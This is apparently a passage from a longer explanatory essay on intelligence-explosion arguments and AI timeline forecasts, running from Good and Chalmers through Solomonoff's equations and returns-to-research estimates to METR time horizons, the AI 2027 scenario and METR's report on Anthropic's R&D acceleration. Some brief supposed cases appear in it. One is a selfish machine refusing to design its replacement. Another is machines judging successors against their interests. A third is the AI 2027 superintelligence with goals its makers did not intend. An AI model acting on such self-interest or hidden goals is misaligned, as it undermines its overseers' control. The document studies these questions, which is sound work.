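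The argument has a gap, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers filled this gap by arguing that if people built the first machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on their work, and so on itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But the reasoning doesn't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes, and an endless series of tiny improvements would not be an explosion.

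Good saw some of these difficulties. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that retrieve information, translate languages and write uninspired poetry, but he thought this unlikely. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can. He also pointed out that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

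### Where Chalmers thought it could fail

Chalmers supported each of his three premises separately. For human-level AI, he argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. For the step past human level, he relied on engineers using a method they can extend. They can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so a system built that way should soon have a better successor. Not every method can be extended like this. Biological reproduction routinely produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses, and making a brain simulation more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the original brain.

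The last step, from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence, depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

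The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition of a new generation already required a minimum improvement, so the objection did not apply to his formal argument. That leaves open whether machines could keep making improvements of that size, and Chalmers agreed that his case may depend largely on the answer. He found it plausible that they could, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. One inventor is weak evidence for a law about all possible designers, especially since Turing could build on other people's mathematics.

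The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines' steady 10% gains would become equal steps that add up much more slowly. To avoid this problem, Chalmers restated the argument in terms of any ability that improves itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write still better programmers, programming ability explodes. Other abilities explode only if they improve along with programming, which he thought more plausible for science than for happiness.

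Even if machines could produce an intelligence explosion, war or an energy shortage might prevent it. People might ban the research, or the machines might decide that building successors was against their interests. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion, so the form can't be what makes Good's argument convincing. Teachers work with pupils whose brains have a fixed capacity, whereas designers of AI can change the capacity itself. Whether that difference is large enough to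 make an intelligence explosion plausible depends on rates of return, which a verbal argument can't determine.

### Solomonoff's equations

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made the first well-known attempt to calculate the rate. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that a company or government keeps buying machines that can do the work of computer scientists. His model has two equations:

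dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here t is the time in years, c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both c and x are 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy a second community of the same size in one year at the starting price. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Solomonoff chose it so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the pace he saw in 1985.

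In the first equation, spending adds machines to the community, and it adds more of them when computing is cheap. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. To combine them, write the second as dx/dt = Acx and replace x on the right with (dc/dt)/R. This gives dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt, which integrates to x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting that into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

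Once c is large, the other terms hardly matter and the growth of c is close to Ac²/2 a year. This is the same kind of growth as in von Foerster's population model, so c becomes infinite at a finite time for any positive R. The times that Solomonoff printed are slightly too long, as integrating the equation directly shows:

| R | Years to infinity, as printed | Years by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
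| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

If spending is a hundredth as much, the community becomes infinite only 17 years later, because human researchers keep making computing cheaper in the meantime. Most of the growth comes very late. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches 100 times its original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

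To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after forty years. With spending of $10 million a year (R = 0.1), the equations would reach infinity 11 years later, in about 2036.

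He did not believe the infinity in his equations. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid before that point. The weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that only faith based on past performance supported the expectation of technologies nobody had discovered yet. So he predicted that the community would grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. This is less cautious than it sounds, because in his equations growth reaches a hundredfold only weeks before it becomes infinite.

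Solomonoff's hardware estimate was reasonable, judging by the graphics cards that came close to Moravec's figure for the brain in 2022. Companies spend far more on AI than $10 million a year, so by these equations infinity should arrive well before 2036. But the equations apply only once a machine can replace a computer scientist, and he had no equation for when that would happen. He guessed that a general theory of problem solving would take between 1 and 50 years, and most likely between 2 and 25. He thought machines that could improve themselves and read English would take another five or ten years, and human-level problem solving in several fields a few years more.

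### The halving series

In a 1996 article, "Staring at the Singularity", Yudkowsky made the machines faster instead of more numerous. Computing speed doubled about every two years, and he assumed that this took two years of researchers' work. Once AI researchers reached human level, they would take two years to double their own speed. At twice the speed, they would do the next two years' work in one year, the one after that in six months, and then in three:

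2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings of computing speed fit into four years. Yudkowsky combined this result with the computing speeds of the time and an estimate of the brain's raw power, and predicted a singularity in 2021. He later marked the article obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion, since a machine could think a million times faster than its designers without having any better ideas. The two could also happen together. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years, though he adds that the laws of physics would limit both.

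Physical work would probably stop the series much earlier. Faster thinking shortens the time needed to design a chip, but engineers still have to build factories and manufacture it. If those steps took even one month per generation, infinitely many generations would take infinitely long. Speed could still become very high, but it would never become infinite.

### From a date to a threshold

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't. By then Yudkowsky thought it more useful to study the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a machine gets by using its intelligence to improve itself.

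He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While k was below 1, the reaction rose and levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further. When k reached 1.0006, the reaction kept growing, doubling every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later. With the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small fraction of the neutrons had not come out with a delay.

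Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, but it separates the question of whether reinvesting an improvement in AI produces at least as much further improvement from the question of how long each round takes. A machine that rewrites its own software can use the improvement almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

Yudkowsky then described three possible outcomes. If most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step, self-improvement fizzles out, and even millions of copies of a mathematician like von Neumann add little. If returns are similar to those seen so far in the world economy, AI speeds up growth, but growth stays gradual. He favoured the third outcome, an explosion. His main evidence was that evolution did not seem to need ever more time for each further gain in our ancestors' intelligence. He also argued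 that economic history is a poor guide, because people could not use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains. He called his version of the evolutionary evidence very oversimplified, and it leaves open whether improvements that were easy for evolution would be easy for an engineer.

### The returns parameter

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson turned the threshold into something researchers can try to measure. They considered a world in which AI systems can do all AI research but the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Any explosion would then have to come from better software, which can be developed without waiting for new factories.

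The result depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Research gets harder because people find the easy improvements first. To double capability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But when the researchers are AI systems, each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do on the same chips. The time for each doubling is the work divided by the workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

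With r = 0.5, the next doubling needs four times the work and has twice the workforce, so it takes twice as long. With r = 1 the two forces balance and the doubling time stays the same. With r = 2, the work grows only 1.41 times, and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson suggest, as a ballpark figure, that software might double every month or two soon after full automation. The table starts from two months:

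| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 170 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.0 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.6 years |

Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, which gives ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, in five years. With r at 0.8, progress would slow steadily and never explode in the mathematical sense, yet a thousandfold gain would still come slightly sooner than at the current pace. With r at 1.2, it would come five times as fast. Over any limited range, the outcome changes gradually with r, and 1 is a sharp boundary only in the long run.

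When r is above 1, the formula again leads to infinity. Eth and Davidson avoid this by assuming that r falls over time, since fixed hardware can do only so much and r must reach zero at that limit. How far an explosion goes then depends on how much room for improvement is left. They think a good deal is left, because the first systems able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up.

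The older models fit the same scheme. Yudkowsky's halving series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which is the limiting case of a very large r. Solomonoff's second equation makes the same assumption, because in it a community of constant size makes computing cheaper by the same percentage every year.

### Diminishing returns

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this assumption in 2011. They described a "complexity brake", in which each further advance in understanding a natural system such as the brain requires more specialised knowledge. Kurzweil answered that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which is not very large. Engineers later built capable language models without first understanding the brain, so the brake did not apply where Allen and Greaves expected it. It could still apply to research on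 AI itself.

Thorstad (2022) generalizes the objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given good enough reasons to accept them. Computer chips are a common example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

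This refutes the idea that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but it does not bring r below 1. Davidson estimated r for computing hardware at about 7 historically, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. Research effort grew a great deal, but computing power per dollar grew far more. At r = 7, each doubling would take 0.55 times as long as the last, close to Yudkowsky's one half. A sceptic therefore has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough to bring r below 1.

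The AI researcher François Chollet tried to show something like this in a 2017 essay. He argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools, but that its progress has been roughly linear even as the number of scientists has grown exponentially. On that measure r would be very low. But progress has been exponential if it is measured by the computing power that science makes available. The choice of scale is as much a problem here as it was for Chalmers's argument, and there is no agreed unit for the progress of science.

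### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, and got 4. They warned that this estimate is especially uncertain. For AI software their best guess was between 1 and 4, partly because measures of efficiency miss new abilities. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 assuming a fixed stock of chips. Within that range, the doubling time could keep getting longer or keep getting shorter.

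*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, models the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software in more detail. The follow-up and the earlier paper both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the follow-up isn't an independent check on r.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI give separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values are all above 1, but the uncertainty is large and includes values below 1. They measured effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections" that owe much to work on computer vision.

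Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's own resources since late 2022. Its computing budget had grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of training grew at about 1.1. They gave computing about two thirds of the weight, so the combined input grew at 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. This estimate leaves out academic researchers, whose numbers and computing resources have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the growth of the combined input and raise r, perhaps above 1.

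### Scarce computing power

The strongest objection to these estimates is that AI researchers need computers to run experiments. In the past the supply of computers grew along with the number of researchers, but during a software explosion only the number of AI researchers would grow.

In one version, Ho and Whitfill assume that computing accounts for two thirds of research output, so doubling the researchers without adding chips raises output by only 26%. The relevant value is then a third of r, which puts all their estimates below 1. With r at 0.96, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. A stricter version assumes that beyond some point researchers can't replace experiments at all. The speed of research then depends only on the chips, and no value of r leads to an explosion.

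Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large supply of AI researchers could spend more effort choosing experiments, removing bugs beforehand and stopping a test as soon as the answer was clear.

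Much depends on whether results from small experiments hold at full scale. If they do, more efficient software lets researchers run more useful tests. If improvements have to be tested on models near the largest size, and that size keeps growing, researchers may not be able to run any more tests than before on the same chips. Eth and Davidson acknowledge a related worry that past progress may have been easy partly because each increase in computing power opened up a new set of simple ideas. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have to keep searching the old set.

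Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. They also point out that the stock of chips would not really be fixed, so progress might not slow down in reality even if it does in their model.

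Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the old data will not settle much. The model behind r was meant for whole economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it assumes that a million researchers who start work today can immediately produce a million times the progress of one. It also counts researchers without accounting for their ability, although endless copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little. They propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. AI companies can also measure how much their models speed up their own research, and some recent forecasts use this speedup directly.

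### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on people's bodies, their upbringing and the tools and knowledge of their civilisation, not on the brain alone. A human brain raised without other people would not invent much. On this view, a machine with a better "brain" would soon be limited by its surroundings, and improving the brain further would not help. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, commenting on Chalmers, also thought he had left out things human intelligence needs, such as understanding and a body.

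Chalmers answered that engineers can supply whatever turns out to be necessary. They can give an AI system a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. This answers the claim that machines can't be intelligent, but it is less effective against the claim that they can't improve quickly, because real surroundings don't speed up when the machine does, and a simulation helps only if it is accurate.

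How much this slows progress depends on the work. Most of what an AI system needs for software research is inside a data centre: code, published papers, test results and the other systems it works with. Its main outside limit is the supply of chips, so for software research Chollet's objection is largely the same as the objection about scarce computing power. A system that designs medicines also has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, however intelligent it is.

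## Forecasts made from measured AI progress

Estimates of the returns parameter rely mostly on records from years when people did nearly all AI research. Forecasters now have more direct evidence because they can measure what AI systems do. They can extend the trend to the point where machines could take over AI research, and add a model of how much AI speeds up its own development before then. This method requires a good measure of ability and a decision about how much ability is enough to take over the research.

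### How METR measures time horizons

The most common measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on tasks that ranged from 66 fragments of software work, each taking between one and thirty seconds, to research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. They then gave the tasks to AI models released over six years.

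Models usually complete the shortest tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, on the blog Second Thoughts, explains that older tests could not show a long trend because models soon got nearly everything right, and researchers then had to write a new test with a different scale. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as models that write complex programs.

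The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours and 49 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for February 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

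An increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures are only roughly comparable because METR changed the tasks in between. It had to change them because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, which is too short to find the limits of a model with a 12-hour horizon. The uncertainty range for that 12-hour estimate was 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

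At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 27 hours grows to a working month (167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028. These dates follow from the trend alone, and a forecaster must still judge whether a machine that can do a month's or a year's work could replace an AI researcher.

### What the tasks leave out

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software development. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. This gap matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the model, but less to a forecaster, because if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, as it roughly has, a tenfold gap delays the forecast by about a year.

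METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work in several ways, which Witkin quotes from METR's own paper in *Against the METR graph*: a computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and very few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake. Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were slow, every model's time horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would change little unless they were especially slow on the longer tasks.

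Time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be four times longer. The post also estimates that horizons on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's. A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to about 10 hours on the company tasks and more than 500 on the easily checked ones.

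Models improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, because developers can then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where this training works well. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs judgement as well as skill at checkable tasks, so a forecast based only on checkable tasks will probably give too early a date.

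### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this type, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes month by month how AI agents might improve until they take over AI research and, by the end of 2027, produce a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that produced the scenario.

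Most of the team thought 2027 was close to the single most likely year. The median of such a forecast, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is usually later than the most likely year, because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades after the most likely year. The team's dates then moved later. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

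In April 2026 that median moved earlier again, to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. New models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need (at 80% success) from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change rests on his judgement of a single model, and on a simple extrapolation it alone makes the date about six months earlier.

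The team came to see this as a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred a new measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If uplift starts at 1.5, for example, successive doublings of the remainder raise uplift to 2, 3 and 5. They extrapolate this growth until uplift reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

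A discussion on Second Thoughts noted that when the team scored the *AI 2027* scenario against events, overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, but uplift was only 17% of the predicted level. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. A few months later, a report from inside Anthropic suggested that AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario.

### METR's report on Anthropic

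Staff from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

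The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models, which outsiders cannot test. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

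METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not easily explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI now causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Researchers at Anthropic still used the models mostly as assistants, and METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

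Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster. He also thought it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

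Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the rate of AI progress need a scale on which each point always represents the same improvement, just as each degree represents the same change in temperature, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. If points near the top of Anthropic's index represent smaller improvements than earlier points did, "twice as fast" overstates the change. Chalmers's argument about machines that are each 10% more intelligent than the last had the same problem. The objection is weaker against forecasts that track what people want to predict, such as the share of research that AI can do.

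### From twice as fast to a date in 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This figure follows from METR's two estimates, that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused 80% of the increase. The increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives about 1.7 when added to the old rate of 1. Rounding 1.9 to two and multiplying the effects of the causes instead of adding them gives almost the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

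*AI 2027* placed this level in spring 2027, so the real world appeared to be five months ahead. The team had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. But the surprise depends heavily on METR's central estimate. Applied to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.24 to 2.6. The bottom of that range would fit the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

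Speeding up all progress 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, and that their growth does not accelerate. The other half, better software, would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research output, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in one of their calculations, doing this by adding only labour would take about 14 times as much of it.

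The team then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They used several simple methods and one complicated one:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
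| Extend employees' own estimates of AI's help exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

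Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more research, but the AI Futures Model includes it. The model generates many possible futures with different settings, and the team kept only those that matched METR's estimate. In the typical future they kept, AI chooses experiments as well as a median human researcher by September 2026, which is one reason the forecast date is so early. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because in most of the futures they had kept, the speed-up was growing even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

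Filtering a model this way keeps only futures that were very unlikely under the model. These are a good guide only if the model was basically right and the world followed an unlikely path. If the model left something out, such as a one-time gain from a new training method, the remaining futures could be badly wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion. The simple extrapolations make fewer assumptions and mostly point to the second half of 2027, but they use much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

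Overall, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### Other evidence that AI does AI research

OpenAI's records of its own research show fast but uneven progress. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models.

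METR has also compared AI and people by cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of working time for each 1% improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models each got up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The agents started from a program that volunteers had already made 33 times faster, so the easy improvements were gone.

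The most dramatic figures come from employees. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the company's. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample and how the company framed the questions. METR's 2025 experiment with experienced programmers gives good reason for this caution, since participants believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously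 since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

Counting code avoids relying on impressions, but it can overstate how much more useful work gets done. The reason came up in a discussion of a model by METR's Thomas Kwa. If half of a programmer's job is something other than coding and AI can't speed it up, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code. If the amount of code more than doubles, either AI has sped up the other half too or the extra code is worth less. One engineer in the discussion described the second case, saying the team tested more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

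### The dispute over 2027

Forecasters who accept METR's estimate disagree about what happens next. Cotra, whose biological anchors had put transformative AI around 2050, now works at METR but did not work on its report. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that most people in the small AI safety community still expect such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

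In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. A twofold speed-up in research, mostly from AI labour, is evidence against the view that scarce computing power already prevents AI from accelerating research, though shortages could still begin to matter later. Anthropic's supply of computing power kept growing during the speed-up, so the episode did not test whether software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.

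The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected most of METR's findings and changed his mind less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small errors in estimating an exponential's rate of acceleration produce large errors in the predicted dates.

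The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts should start from companies' records of real work instead of benchmarks. He says that at an 80% success rate, the time horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. The horizon inside OpenAI does look much shorter than METR's. OpenAI's agents still succeeded less than 50% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's horizon for the best public models was 27 hours.

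OpenAI's figures give Naam less support on the rate of growth. In October its agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At that low success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Slower growth at an 80% success rate would suggest that the difficulty of the work agents attempt is rising faster than their reliability. A company can use an unreliable agent for research if its results are easy to check, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the checking as well.

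Some of these forecasts can soon be tested. The filtered model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, so if none has appeared by the end of that month, that will be only weak evidence against the model. Each further month without one will count more heavily against its early date. The AI Futures team's forecast covers all of 2027, and Mowshowitz's could not be clearly wrong before the end of 2028.

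## Expert predictions and how the record has scored

Every forecasting method needs some judgement, if only about which data to use and how much ability counts as human-level. Many forecasters use judgement alone. An expert names a year for human-level AI, or a researcher surveys hundreds of experts and reports the median answer.

Experts tend to judge well when they make the same sort of decision many times and soon learn whether they were right. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that predicting when human-level AI will arrive has nearly every feature that makes experts perform badly. No such machine has existed, and people who predict one may wait decades for feedback. People are also better at predicting how long steady work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. As an example, Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians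 would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Inc. Russia reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026.

### Turing, Simon, Minsky and Legg

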